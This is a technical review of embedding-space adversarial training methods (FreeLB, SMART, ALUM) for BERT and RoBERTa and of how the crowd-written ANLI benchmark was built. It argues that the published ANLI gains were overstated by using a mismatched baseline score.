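# Embedding-space adversarial training on human-written adversarial and out-of-distribution NLP benchmarks

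## What embedding-space adversarial training optimises

Embedding-space adversarial training trains language models on small changes to embeddings, the numbers that represent words. At each step, an algorithm searches for a change that disturbs the model's output as much as possible, then adjusts the model so that the same change disturbs it less. The best-known versions, FreeLB, SMART and ALUM, date from 2019 and 2020, soon after BERT's release in 2018. All three raised scores on ordinary language tests. The SMART and ALUM papers also reported gains on tests that people had written to make models fail, mainly ANLI, and described those gains as robustness. Judging that description requires knowing what the training optimises.

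### Pretraining, fine-tuning and embeddings

A model of this kind learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict hidden words in a large amount of unlabelled text (15 per cent of the words, in BERT's recipe). In fine-tuning, a new top layer for a particular task replaces the original one, and training continues on a much smaller set of labelled examples. RoBERTa, the model behind most of the results discussed here, has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on about 160 GB of text, compared with 13 GB for BERT.

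The most important task here is natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether a text entails a second sentence, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, "A woman is playing the violin on a crowded platform" entails "Someone is making music", contradicts "The platform is empty", and leaves open "The woman is waiting for a train". A model's clean accuracy is its score on new examples drawn in the same way as its training data, not altered or chosen for difficulty.

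The model first splits text into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. In the smaller BERT model, each embedding has 768 numbers, and a sentence becomes a matrix with one row per piece. Adversarial training came out of image recognition, where an algorithm can change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error. This doesn't work directly on words, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". There are many points between their embeddings, however, so an algorithm can use calculus to find the direction that raises the error and move the embeddings slightly that way.

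Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, cite evidence that adversarial training reduces image models' clean accuracy by up to 10 per cent on one standard dataset and 15 per cent on another. Earlier work had found that it increased the clean accuracy of language models, and the FreeLB team set out to exploit this effect. They state that they are studying generalisation rather than security.

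### Two objectives

Write $x$ for the embedded sentence, $y$ for its correct label, $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ for the change added to the embedding. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The worst-case-loss objective puts a maximum inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

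The radius $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. This objective rewards the model for giving the correct label at the worst point in a small neighbourhood around each example. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method from image work, optimises it directly, and FreeLB optimises a closely related objective.

SMART and ALUM use a smoothness objective. They keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty on how far the prediction moves:

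$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell_s\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

In Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, the distance $\ell_s$ for classification tasks is the symmetrised KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the labels,

$$\ell_s(P,Q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} + \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

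Suppose a model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on a clean sentence, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on the perturbed one. The smoothness penalty is about 0.20 whatever the correct label $y$ is, because $y$ does not appear in it. The worst-case loss on the perturbed sentence is 0.51 if the correct label is entailment and 2.30 if it is contradiction. The smoothness penalty therefore encourages a prediction to stay stable under perturbation even when it is wrong, and only the ordinary loss trains the model to correct it.

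Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), who introduced ALUM in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, prefer the smoothness form because labels can be noisy. In pretraining, the label is the hidden word, and often several other words would fit the gap just as well. It therefore makes sense to train the model to keep its prediction stable under perturbation, rather than to insist on that one word.

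For a model with one input and one weight that predicts $\theta x$, the worst-case squared error is $(|\theta x - y| + \epsilon|\theta|)^2$, which penalises a steep slope most where the model is already wrong. The smoothness objective becomes $(\theta x - y)^2 + \alpha\epsilon^2\theta^2$, which is ridge regression, a standard remedy for overfitting. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) make nearly the same calculation with a fixed $\delta$. Their smoothness estimate of the slope is $\sum xy / \sum(x^2+\delta^2)$, which shrinks the ordinary estimate, $\sum xy/\sum x^2$, towards zero. They then trained a single neuron 25 times on noisy data with a true slope of one half. The estimates varied less with the worst-case loss, but at the higher noise level they were more accurate with the smoothness objective.

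A transformer is not linear, so the penalty applies to how sharply the output changes near each example, not directly to the weights. The resemblance is still not a coincidence, since Jiang and colleagues present SMART as a remedy for overfitting. In their account, a huge model fine-tuned aggressively on a few thousand labels memorises them, and the penalty limits this.

### One training step

Here is a single step of SMART with the settings its paper gives.

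1. The algorithm embeds a batch of sentences and adds random noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$. Without the noise there would be no direction to follow. At $\delta = 0$ the clean and perturbed predictions coincide, the penalty sits at its minimum, and its gradient is zero.
2. It runs the model on the clean and the noisy version, computes the symmetrised KL divergence, and takes the gradient of that number with respect to the noisy embedding. The weights stay fixed.
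3. It divides the gradient by its largest entry and moves the embedding uphill along it, with a step size of $10^{-3}$.
4. It projects the result back into the neighbourhood by clipping every coordinate to within $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ of its original value.
5. It runs the model on the clipped embedding, adds the penalty to the ordinary loss, and updates the weights.

SMART takes a single ascent step, which is a hundred times longer than the radius. Any coordinate whose gradient exceeds about two per cent of the largest one therefore overshoots and ends up at the edge of the box, more or less regardless of the starting noise.

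ALUM's published algorithm looks the same except that it leaves out the division in the third step. Very close to $x$, the penalty is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ gives the curvature in each direction. Its gradient, $H\delta$, is tiny because $\delta$ is tiny. Without that division, a step of size $10^{-3}$ turns $\delta$ into $(I + 0.001H)\delta$, so the noise changes noticeably only in directions where the curvature is in the hundreds. In a flatter model, the adversarial perturbation remains roughly the random noise it started as.

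FreeLB's main contribution is to make better use of the computation in PGD adversarial training. Building a $K$-step PGD adversary takes $K$ forward and backward passes before the weights are updated. Each backward pass can also produce gradients for the weights with almost no extra computation, but PGD discards them. FreeLB averages these gradients over the $K$ steps and makes one update at the end, as if the batch were $K$ times larger. Zhu and colleagues also reuse the same dropout mask (the random choice of units to switch off during training) at every ascent step, because otherwise each step would attack a slightly different network.

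FreeLB collects the first set of those gradients at the random starting point, before any ascent. Under the published formula, the starting perturbation has a typical length of about 0.58 of the radius. With $K = 2$, the setting for the large NLI dataset MNLI, half of the training signal comes from a purely random perturbation and half from one that has taken a single gradient step.

SMART has a further ingredient, a Bregman proximal term, which penalises the updated model for predicting differently from a running average of its own earlier versions:

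$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{F}(\theta) + \mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the smoothness objective above and $\tilde\theta_t$ denotes the averaged weights. This term uses clean inputs and keeps fine-tuning from moving the model too quickly away from what it learned in pretraining. SMART's scores therefore combine the effects of an adversarial method and a non-adversarial one.

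Liu and colleagues dropped the term because it was too slow, and found it largely unnecessary if they trained with the ordinary objective first and then added the penalty. They also used the method in pretraining. Their BERT model trains for a million steps on Wikipedia, with the penalty active in the last 500,000, and their RoBERTa model continues for 100,000 further steps on 82 GB of text. Each adversarial step takes about one and a half times as long as an ordinary one. The model the paper calls ALUM then gets standard fine-tuning, so perturbations are applied only while it learns to predict masked words, never to NLI examples. A separate variant adds adversarial fine-tuning.

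The radii and step sizes for FreeLB below are those for the main tasks of GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tests.

| | FreeLB | SMART | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | worst-case loss | smoothness penalty | smoothness penalty |
| Limit applies to | whole sentence | each coordinate | each coordinate |
| Radius $\epsilon$ | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Ascent step size | 0.025 to 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
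| Ascent steps | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of penalty | no separate penalty | 1, 3 or 5 | 10 in pretraining, 1 in fine-tuning |

### How small is the neighbourhood?

None of the three papers compares $\epsilon$ with the distance between two words. For SMART and ALUM the measurement is hardly necessary, because a second word would fall inside the box only if its vector matched the first to within a hundred-thousandth in all 768 coordinates, and a model could barely tell two such words apart.

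BERT initialises its word embeddings with random values of standard deviation 0.02, which puts two vectors about 0.8 apart. Training moves the vectors, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. SMART's published radius lets a single word move at most $\sqrt{768}\times 10^{-5}$, or about 0.0003, and by this estimate the word's nearest neighbour is thousands of times farther away than that.

FreeLB allows much larger perturbations than SMART. On MNLI, it limits the displacement of the whole sentence to 0.2, which for a sentence of 40 word pieces is more than a hundred times the largest displacement SMART's box allows. Applied entirely to one word, a displacement of 0.2 would cover perhaps a quarter of the distance to another word. FreeLB's largest setting, 0.6 for a sentiment task, would come fairly close to reaching one. Spread evenly over 40 words, 0.2 moves each by about 0.03.

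The published SMART radius is so small that it is unclear how it could regularise anything. On the 40-piece sentence, the perturbation has a length of at most 0.0018. For the quadratic penalty to add even 0.01 to the loss, the curvature along the perturbation would have to be around 6,500. Fine-tuned models may be that sharp in places, or the code may differ from the published method.

At least one public implementation of SMART, the third-party *smart pytorch* (Schneider, 2022), does not clip the perturbation. It adds the scaled gradient to the starting noise, then divides each word's result by its own largest entry plus $\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero and does not set a radius. Random noise of size $10^{-5}$ over 768 coordinates has a largest entry of about $3.4\times10^{-5}$, and with the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ the division increases that entry to about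 0.97. That is close to a hundred thousand times the radius in the SMART paper.

The direction is still nearly random because, as in ALUM's algorithm, the gradient is not normalised before the step. Schneider's worked example weights the penalty at 0.02, while the paper uses 1 to 5, which would make sense if Schneider had found the penalty large.

The authors did not write this version, so it is not conclusive evidence of what they ran, but their toolkit appears to perform the same operations in the same order. If the published models were trained with that toolkit, they were trained on large, mostly random perturbations, and the figure of $10^{-5}$ describes the starting noise better than the neighbourhood.

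A perturbation of a given radius changes a short embedding vector proportionally more than a long one. *SiFT for Improved Generalization* therefore normalises each embedding before perturbing it. Kanashiro Pereira, Taya and Kobayashi (2021), in *Multi-Layer Random Perturbation Training for Improving Model Generalization*, use randomly sampled noise from the outset, with the same aim of improving robustness and generalisation.

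### From smooth predictions to human adversaries

The argument for calling these methods a defence is that training on small perturbations makes the model locally smooth, meaning that its prediction hardly changes near each example. On this argument, the smoothness protects the model when someone rewrites the text, so the model resists people trying to fool it.

Zhu and colleagues tested the opening claim that adversarial training produces smoothness. They took development examples that all the compared models classified correctly and ran 2,000 gradient steps to find the largest rise in loss inside a small ball around each one. On a small entailment task, the median rise was 0.00051 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00030 for FreeLB. On a paraphrase task, the medians were 0.0102 and 0.0036, respectively. FreeLB was the smoothest on all three datasets tested.

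With plain PGD, however, the median rise in loss on a grammaticality task was about twenty times that of ordinary fine-tuning, so optimising a worst case does not guarantee a smooth model. The rises also have a long tail that the medians don't show. On the entailment task, the standard deviation for ordinary fine-tuning was about 1.5, thousands of times the median. The balls tested were at most slightly larger than those used in training, so the results support the claim for FreeLB only at about that distance from the inputs. Jiang and colleagues argue from the form of SMART's penalty that it produces smooth models, and they report accuracy but do not measure the rise in loss.

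Robustness to small embedding perturbations doesn't easily carry over to rewritten text, because the adversary used in training must stay inside a ball around the original embedding, and substituting a real word moves the embedding outside that ball. At SMART's published radius, the ball contains no other word's embedding, so smoothness inside it doesn't limit what the model does at another word's embedding. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-based adversary "strictly stronger" than a text-based one because it can reach points that correspond to no text, but that is true of an adversary that can move anywhere, not one confined to a ball.

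The step could still hold. A larger radius, whether FreeLB's or the accidental one in the code, brings the perturbations nearer to the scale of real substitutions. Smoothing around hundreds of thousands of examples might also make the function vary less sharply between them. Liu and colleagues similarly hypothesise that perturbing embeddings may keep the altered inputs closer to the region real sentences occupy than perturbing raw input does, but they leave the analysis to future work.

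Altinisik and colleagues compared the approaches on sentiment analysis under several automatic attacks. They concluded that training on altered text, or augmenting the data before training, gave better robustness, while embedding-space training significantly improved generalisation. The ridge-regression picture would predict roughly this result.

The conclusion about human adversaries needs even more support. A word-substitution attack starts from a sentence with a known label, so one can require the prediction to stay the same. A person trying to fool an NLI model writes a new sentence with whatever label they intend. There is no original for the prediction to match, and if the new sentence resembles a training sentence, the writer may be relying on the label being different. Jiang and colleagues move from "robustness to adversarial attack" to the human-written ANLI set in consecutive sentences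 without justifying the step, and the smoothness penalty cannot justify it. If SMART and ALUM do better on sentences that people wrote to defeat a model, the improvement must come about in the same way as an improvement on any other unseen sentence.

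## What the human-written ANLI benchmark measures

The claims that SMART and ALUM are robust to human adversaries rest mostly on ANLI (Adversarial NLI). Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built it because models were catching up with human scores on standard language benchmarks soon after their release. They paid crowdworkers to write NLI examples that a strong model would get wrong, trained a better model on those examples, and then had the workers try to fool that one. Every example in the test set fooled a model, which makes ANLI relevant to claims about human adversaries, but that model is usually not the one whose score a later paper reports.

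### How writers attacked a model

Each writer received a context (a passage of several sentences) and a target label. They then wrote a hypothesis, the second sentence of an NLI pair, for which the target label was correct but which they expected the model to label differently. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label and could adjust the next attempt. The writer continued until the model chose a wrong label, with a limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Writers also explained why they thought the model had failed, and earned a bonus for each model error that other people confirmed.

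Two other workers then labelled the pair, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. The development and test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and whose label the verifiers confirmed. The training set also includes pairs that the model got right, which nobody checked, and pairs where the verifiers overruled the writer.

In one example from the second round, the passage defines a melee weapon as one for fighting hand to hand, "by contrast with ranged weapons", which work from afar. The writer needed a contradiction and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model answered entailment, probably because nearly every word of the hypothesis occurs in the passage and the contradiction depends on the brief phrase "by contrast with". The first two verifiers split between contradiction and neutral, and a third chose contradiction. The neutral vote is defensible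 because the passage says what melee weapons are for but never quite says that they are bad at anything else.

### The three rounds

The first model was BERT-large, fine-tuned on MNLI and SNLI, an older NLI dataset built from image captions. The second and third were RoBERTa-large models, each trained on more data than the one before, including FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that the team converted to NLI. For these two rounds, the team trained several copies from different random seeds and picked one at random at each turn so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

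| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large, several copies | RoBERTa-large, several copies |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | the same plus round 2 |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
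| Attempts that produced a confirmed error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

Checking mattered more as the models improved. The verifiers confirmed about 62 per cent of the apparent model errors in round 1 but only about 49 per cent in rounds 2 and 3. In about half the cases where RoBERTa seemed to be wrong, the writer had the label wrong or people could not agree on it.

Nie and colleagues also excluded some writers' examples from the training data. Test examples by these writers form the exclusive-annotator subset, ANLI-E, which helps detect models that score well because they have learned how particular people write.

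### What a fixed test set can show

A good ANLI score could mean that a model resists people who are trying to fool it, or only that it correctly labels some examples that fooled an earlier model. It could also mean that the model handles difficult inference, regardless of who wrote the examples or why.

Measuring a model's resistance to a live adversary requires having people attack that model and counting how often they succeed. Nie and colleagues did this for the models they attacked. Writers needed 3.4 tries on average to fool BERT and 6.4 to fool the RoBERTa models of round 2, and the rate of confirmed errors fell by more than half. The comparison is rough because the limit on tries doubled and the pay rose between rounds, but it suggests that RoBERTa was harder to fool.

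The fixed test set gives the opposite ranking. On round 2's test examples, the RoBERTa model that writers were attacking scores 19.3 per cent, while BERT trained only on SNLI and MNLI scores 28.9. Random guessing would score 33. RoBERTa scores lower because the procedure kept only examples that a RoBERTa model had got wrong. For the same reason, the BERT model attacked in round 1 scores zero on that round. The attacked RoBERTa models score about 20 per cent rather than zero because writers faced several copies, and one copy sometimes gets right an example that fooled another.

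| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All | ANLI-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 (attacked) | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 49.3 | 44.2 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 31.1 | 31.4 |
| RoBERTa: with FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 (attacked) | 22.0 | 35.8 | 36.8 |
| RoBERTa: with FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (attacked) | 43.7 | 41.4 |
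| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 49.7 |

A static ANLI score directly measures whether a model gets right what BERT or RoBERTa got wrong in 2019. It can't measure resistance to a live adversary, because the writer is no longer there to respond. If the melee-weapons hypothesis had failed to fool the model, its writer would have looked at the probabilities and tried another wording. When a later model gets the recorded example right, nobody tries another wording on it.

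There is better evidence that ANLI tests difficult inference. After round 1, annotators wrote examples to fool RoBERTa, not BERT. If those examples exploited only RoBERTa's own weaknesses, BERT should have got most of them right, as it does on MNLI, where it scores about 86 per cent. Instead, it scores slightly below chance. Some of the difficulty the two models share may still come from shortcuts they both learned in fine-tuning, since they were fine-tuned on mostly the same data.

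Training on ANLI's own examples raises accuracy on the benchmark even when the total amount of training data stays the same. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with ANLI data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the development sets rose from 48.0 to 73.3 in round 1, from 24.8 to 42.4 in round 2 and from 31.1 to 40.5 in round 3, with no loss on SNLI or MNLI. They describe this kind of improvement as robustness, but most of it appears only when the training data include the round being tested. BERT scores 28.8 on round 3 with no ANLI training, 29.3 after training on round 1, 33.4 after rounds 1 and 2, and 46.1 after all three. Training on earlier rounds helped BERT only modestly on later ones, even though the writers of the later rounds were trying to fool a different model.

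Models seem to learn some of the ANLI writers' writing habits from the training data. RoBERTa trained on all the data but given only the hypotheses scores 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 on the three rounds. With the context it scores 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4, so the context adds only 2.6 and 1.6 points on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test sets are extremely hard. They rule out poor training data as the cause of the low scores by showing that RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone does as well on MNLI as BERT trained on far more SNLI and MNLI data. Their conclusion seems right, but the small difference also means that a method could gain a few points on rounds 2 and 3 by getting better at guessing labels from hypotheses.

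Results on the exclusive-annotator subset (ANLI-E) support the same conclusion. Nie and colleagues call the difference between ANLI-E and the whole test set negligible. That is true for models with no ANLI training, but the difference grows as more rounds of ANLI data are added. For BERT trained without FEVER, accuracy on ANLI-E is 0.8 points lower after one round of training data, 1.4 after two and 4.2 after three. For RoBERTa, it is 4.0 points lower after three rounds. Since the whole test set includes the ANLI-E examples, the gap between them and the rest is wider. This is what one would expect if the models were partly learning the habits of familiar writers, and four points is not negligible when the differences between methods are only a few points.

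### The handicap of the attacked model

If a test consists of one model's failures, a second model can do better on it by making fewer mistakes or just by making different ones, because the test leaves out the examples that would expose the new mistakes. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, think this gives researchers a reason to build models "that are different without being better", for example by pretraining on text that the attacked model had never seen. They add that building a test this way can remove whole skills that the attacked model has already mastered, so a model that has lost one of those skills wouldn't score lower.

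Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on 18 pretrained models. Most of their evidence comes from automatic filtering. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and dropped every test example that these classifiers reliably got right. The remaining examples were harder for all the models, but a model that shared its pretraining with the filtering model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The filter also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed.

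Phang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, and RoBERTa-large, the model attacked in those rounds, fell markedly below it. Only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, did better than chance. Phang and colleagues did not use SiFT, the embedding perturbation that DeBERTa's developers used in fine-tuning. They caution that they cannot draw strong conclusions about ANLI because their sample included only two attacked models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large.

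The original ANLI scores add some support. With identical training data, RoBERTa beats BERT by 5 points on MNLI and by 16.4 on round 1, where writers attacked BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, where they attacked RoBERTa, its lead shrinks to 0.6 and 0.9. Without any ANLI training, RoBERTa does worse than BERT on both of those rounds. The writers did not face that particular RoBERTa model, so the handicap evidently extends to closely related models.

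Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who include several of ANLI's creators, reply to the objection in *Dynabench*, which presents a platform for collecting such data continuously. They propose attacking ensembles of different architectures, and had started a fourth NLI round with two. They also recommend scoring models on every round as well as on good conventional tests. On ANLI, they say, results do not differ dramatically across models, so this is not necessarily a big problem yet. They concede that the criticism is "very valid" for models that don't exist when the data are collected, and can only hope that today's models are good enough for their mistakes to be representative.

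How much it matters that ANLI handicaps models like those its writers attacked depends on the size of the difference being measured. A handicap of several points hardly matters next to a fall from about 90 per cent on MNLI to 25 per cent on round 2, and ANLI is plainly a hard test for every model. The handicap matters a good deal when comparing two ways of fine-tuning the same model, because the gap between them is much smaller. SMART and ALUM's ANLI gains are measured against ordinary fine-tuning, and for RoBERTa that baseline is a close relative of the model attacked in rounds 2 and 3. A smoothness penalty changes which examples a model gets wrong, so part of any gain in those rounds could come from becoming less like the attacked model. Round 1 is the cleaner comparison for RoBERTa, because its writers were fooling BERT.

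ANLI's test rounds, with 1,000 to 1,200 examples each, are also small enough for sampling error to be a problem. Bowman and Dahl's requirements include a test large enough to detect the improvements that matter, which for a one-point gain typically means a few thousand examples. If exactly one of two models is right on 200 of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a 95 per cent margin of error of nearly three points either way.

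Bowman and Dahl are more favourable to live competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each system. Here, such a competition would have the same writers try to fool an ordinary RoBERTa and one trained with SMART, without knowing which was which, and would count the tries they needed for each.

### Which inferences fail, and how good the labels are

For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), one linguist spent several hundred hours tagging each of the 3,200 development pairs with the kinds of reasoning needed to reach its label. A second annotator tagged 200 of the same pairs and agreed with the first on 92 per cent of the decisions about broad types of reasoning.

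Reasoning from plausibility or outside facts is the most common type of inference, present in 58 to 64 per cent of pairs in each round. A news report about a biker who hit a lamppost, for example, entails "The Lamppost was stationary" only for a reader who knows lampposts don't move. Standard inferences such as negation, comparison and word meaning rise from 31 per cent of pairs in round 1 to 50 per cent in round 3. About a quarter of pairs require working out who or what a phrase refers to, and slightly more involve wordplay, rearranged syntax or what a speaker implies.

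Numerical reasoning falls from 41 per cent of pairs in round 1 to 20 per cent in round 3. Williams and colleagues suggest that training on round 1 may have made the next model better with numbers, which pushed writers towards other ways of fooling it. The change of sources explains the drop in round 3 better, because 39.7 per cent of Wikipedia pairs involve numerical reasoning, compared with 3.5 per cent of fiction pairs. If the Wikipedia figure pools all three rounds, as it appears to, about 40 per cent of round 3's Wikipedia pairs still involved numerical reasoning, about the same share as in round 1.

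Across the models that Williams and colleagues compared, reference was the hardest type, followed by tricky linguistic cases and outside knowledge, but the differences were small. On round 2, the RoBERTa model that writers would attack in round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.41 on reference pairs and 0.50 on numerical ones, with the other main types in between, so it had no single weak spot that a method could repair. It is also unclear how keeping predictions stable under tiny changes to embeddings would teach a model outside knowledge, except by helping it make better use of what it learned in pretraining.

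The linguist disagreed with the official label on 3.3 per cent of pairs in round 1, 2.5 in round 2 and 2.2 in round 3, and found roughly another 3 per cent ambiguous. Some labels also go out of date. One pair includes the claim that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The official label is entailment because two films have that name, from 1978 and 2004, and the writer was working in 2019.

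Agreement among the original workers was typical for the field. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74, 0.67 and 0.68 on the test sets for the three rounds, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. Errors at this rate can't explain scores near 50 per cent. But ambiguity may be more common than one expert's tags suggest. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found 20 per cent of examples across several entailment datasets to be significantly ambiguous.

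There seems to be no later audit of ANLI's labels that collected many new judgements per example. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which separates annotation errors from legitimate disagreement, uses other NLI data. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that ANLI's round 3 was the hardest of five NLI benchmarks for that year's large pretrained models, but their manual check covered MNLI. They examined 40 predictions that were wrong according to the official labels and found some ambiguity about the right answer in every case. It is an open question whether the ANLI examples that strong models still miss are also ambiguous.

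## How much SMART and ALUM gain on ANLI

SMART raises RoBERTa-large's test accuracy on ANLI by 3.4 points and ALUM raises it by 3.3, when each is compared with the correct baseline. Jiang and colleagues claim 7.4 points for SMART. Liu and colleagues claim 7.3 for ALUM, which scores 57.0 against 49.7 for the ordinary model. Gains as large as those claimed, on examples that people wrote to fool a model, would be the best evidence that training on embedding perturbations helps against human adversaries. Neither team reports training its own ordinary RoBERTa-large on ANLI. Both took its scores from Nie and colleagues and subtracted the wrong one. An inconsistency in the original table may reduce the corrected gains to about 2 points.

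### A subset score in the test column

In their main table, Nie and colleagues report test scores for each round of ANLI, the whole ANLI test set, and the exclusive-annotator subset (ANLI-E). RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI, scores 53.7 on the whole test set and 49.7 on the subset.

Liu and colleagues report RoBERTa's 53.7 as a development score and its 49.7 as the test score. Their 7.3-point gain therefore compares ALUM's accuracy on all 3,200 test examples with RoBERTa's accuracy on only those by unfamiliar writers. On the same examples, the gain is 57.0 − 53.7 = 3.3 points. They also claim a 5.0-point lead over XLNet, another pretrained model of about RoBERTa's size, but that lead is 1.9 points when both models are scored on the same examples.

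Liu and colleagues' own table shows signs of the mix-up. BERT-large has a test score of 44.2, which is 3.2 points below the smaller BERT-base that they trained themselves. The three models whose scores they borrowed all seem to lose 3 to 5 points from development to test, while the four they trained lose 0.7 to 2.5.

Jiang and colleagues correctly list the borrowed scores under test in their table, but in the text they report gains of 3.4 points on the development set and 7.4 on the test set, which would make sense only if the columns were swapped. They seem to have corrected the table but not the text. SMART scores 57.1 on both sets, so the 3.4-point gain they report for the development set is actually the gain on the test set.

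The same error inflates the reported gain for the combined method, which applies SMART's adversarial fine-tuning on top of ALUM's adversarial pretraining. Liu and colleagues report a development score 1.1 points above ALUM alone and 5.1 above RoBERTa. ALUM scores 57.7 on the development set, so the combination scores 58.8. The 5.1-point gain comes from subtracting RoBERTa's test score, 53.7, from the combination's development score.

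Others may well have been confused too. Nie and colleagues list other teams' results on a leaderboard in ANLI's public repository. A note there, dated January 2021, explains that the BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa rows are test scores and recommends that papers report test results.

### Three scores for one ordinary model

The 53.7 has a problem of its own. The three rounds have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 test examples, and RoBERTa scores 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 on them. Its accuracy on the whole set should therefore be

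$$\frac{1000\times 73.8 + 1000\times 48.9 + 1200\times 44.4}{3200} = 55.0.$$

Rounding can't explain a difference of 1.3 points. The same calculation reproduces the printed totals in the table's other ten rows to within a tenth of a point. The row that doesn't match is the one SMART and ALUM used as their baseline.

Nie and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and it is unknown which figure is the misprint. The 53.7 likely comes from their study of models that see only the hypothesis, which includes for comparison a RoBERTa that sees the full input and has the same training data. It scores 72.1, 48.4 and 42.7 on the three rounds, for a weighted mean of 53.7. Its MNLI scores also differ slightly from those in the main table, so it seems to be a separate training run. Perhaps the team retrained the model and updated the round scores but not the total. In that case, the total that matches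 the round scores is 55.0. If the round scores are the mistake instead, the gains of 3.3 and 3.4 stand.

The repository also has another ordinary RoBERTa-large that anyone can download. It was trained on the same four datasets and does slightly better than either of the others.

| Ordinary RoBERTa-large (test accuracy) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Weighted total | ALUM's gain | SMART's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
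| Hypothesis-only study | 72.1 | 48.4 | 42.7 | 53.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Main table (printed total 53.7) | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 | +2.0 | +2.1 |
| Released model | 73.6 | 49.3 | 45.5 | 55.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |

On the development set, the released model scores 73.8, 50.8 and 46.1, which average 56.2. SMART gains 0.9 points over that average, ALUM 1.5 and the two combined 2.6. These figures could overstate ALUM's gain, because Liu and colleagues used the development set to choose which version of each model to keep, although the released model may have had the same advantage.

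A gain much above 3 points is hard to defend for either method on this evidence. A gain of 1.5 to 2 points is more plausible, which is less than a third of what the papers claim.

### Gains by round

The next table gives test accuracy, with the gain over the matching baseline in brackets. For RoBERTa-large trained on all the data, the baseline accuracies are 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4, taken from the main table.

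| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, RoBERTa-large, all data | 72.4 (−1.4) | 49.8 (+0.9) | 50.3 (+5.9) | 57.1 (+2.1) |
| ALUM, RoBERTa-large, all data | 72.3 (−1.5) | 52.1 (+3.2) | 48.4 (+4.0) | 57.0 (+2.0) |
| SMART, RoBERTa-large, ANLI only | 72.4 (+1.1) | 50.3 (+7.0) | 49.5 (+6.5) | 56.9 (+5.0) |
| ALUM, BERT-base, against ordinary BERT-base | 61.3 (+6.2) | 45.9 (+0.9) | 44.3 (+1.2) | 50.1 (+2.7) |
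| The same, against longer-trained BERT-base | 61.3 (+3.6) | 45.9 (+2.2) | 44.3 (+1.3) | 50.1 (+2.3) |

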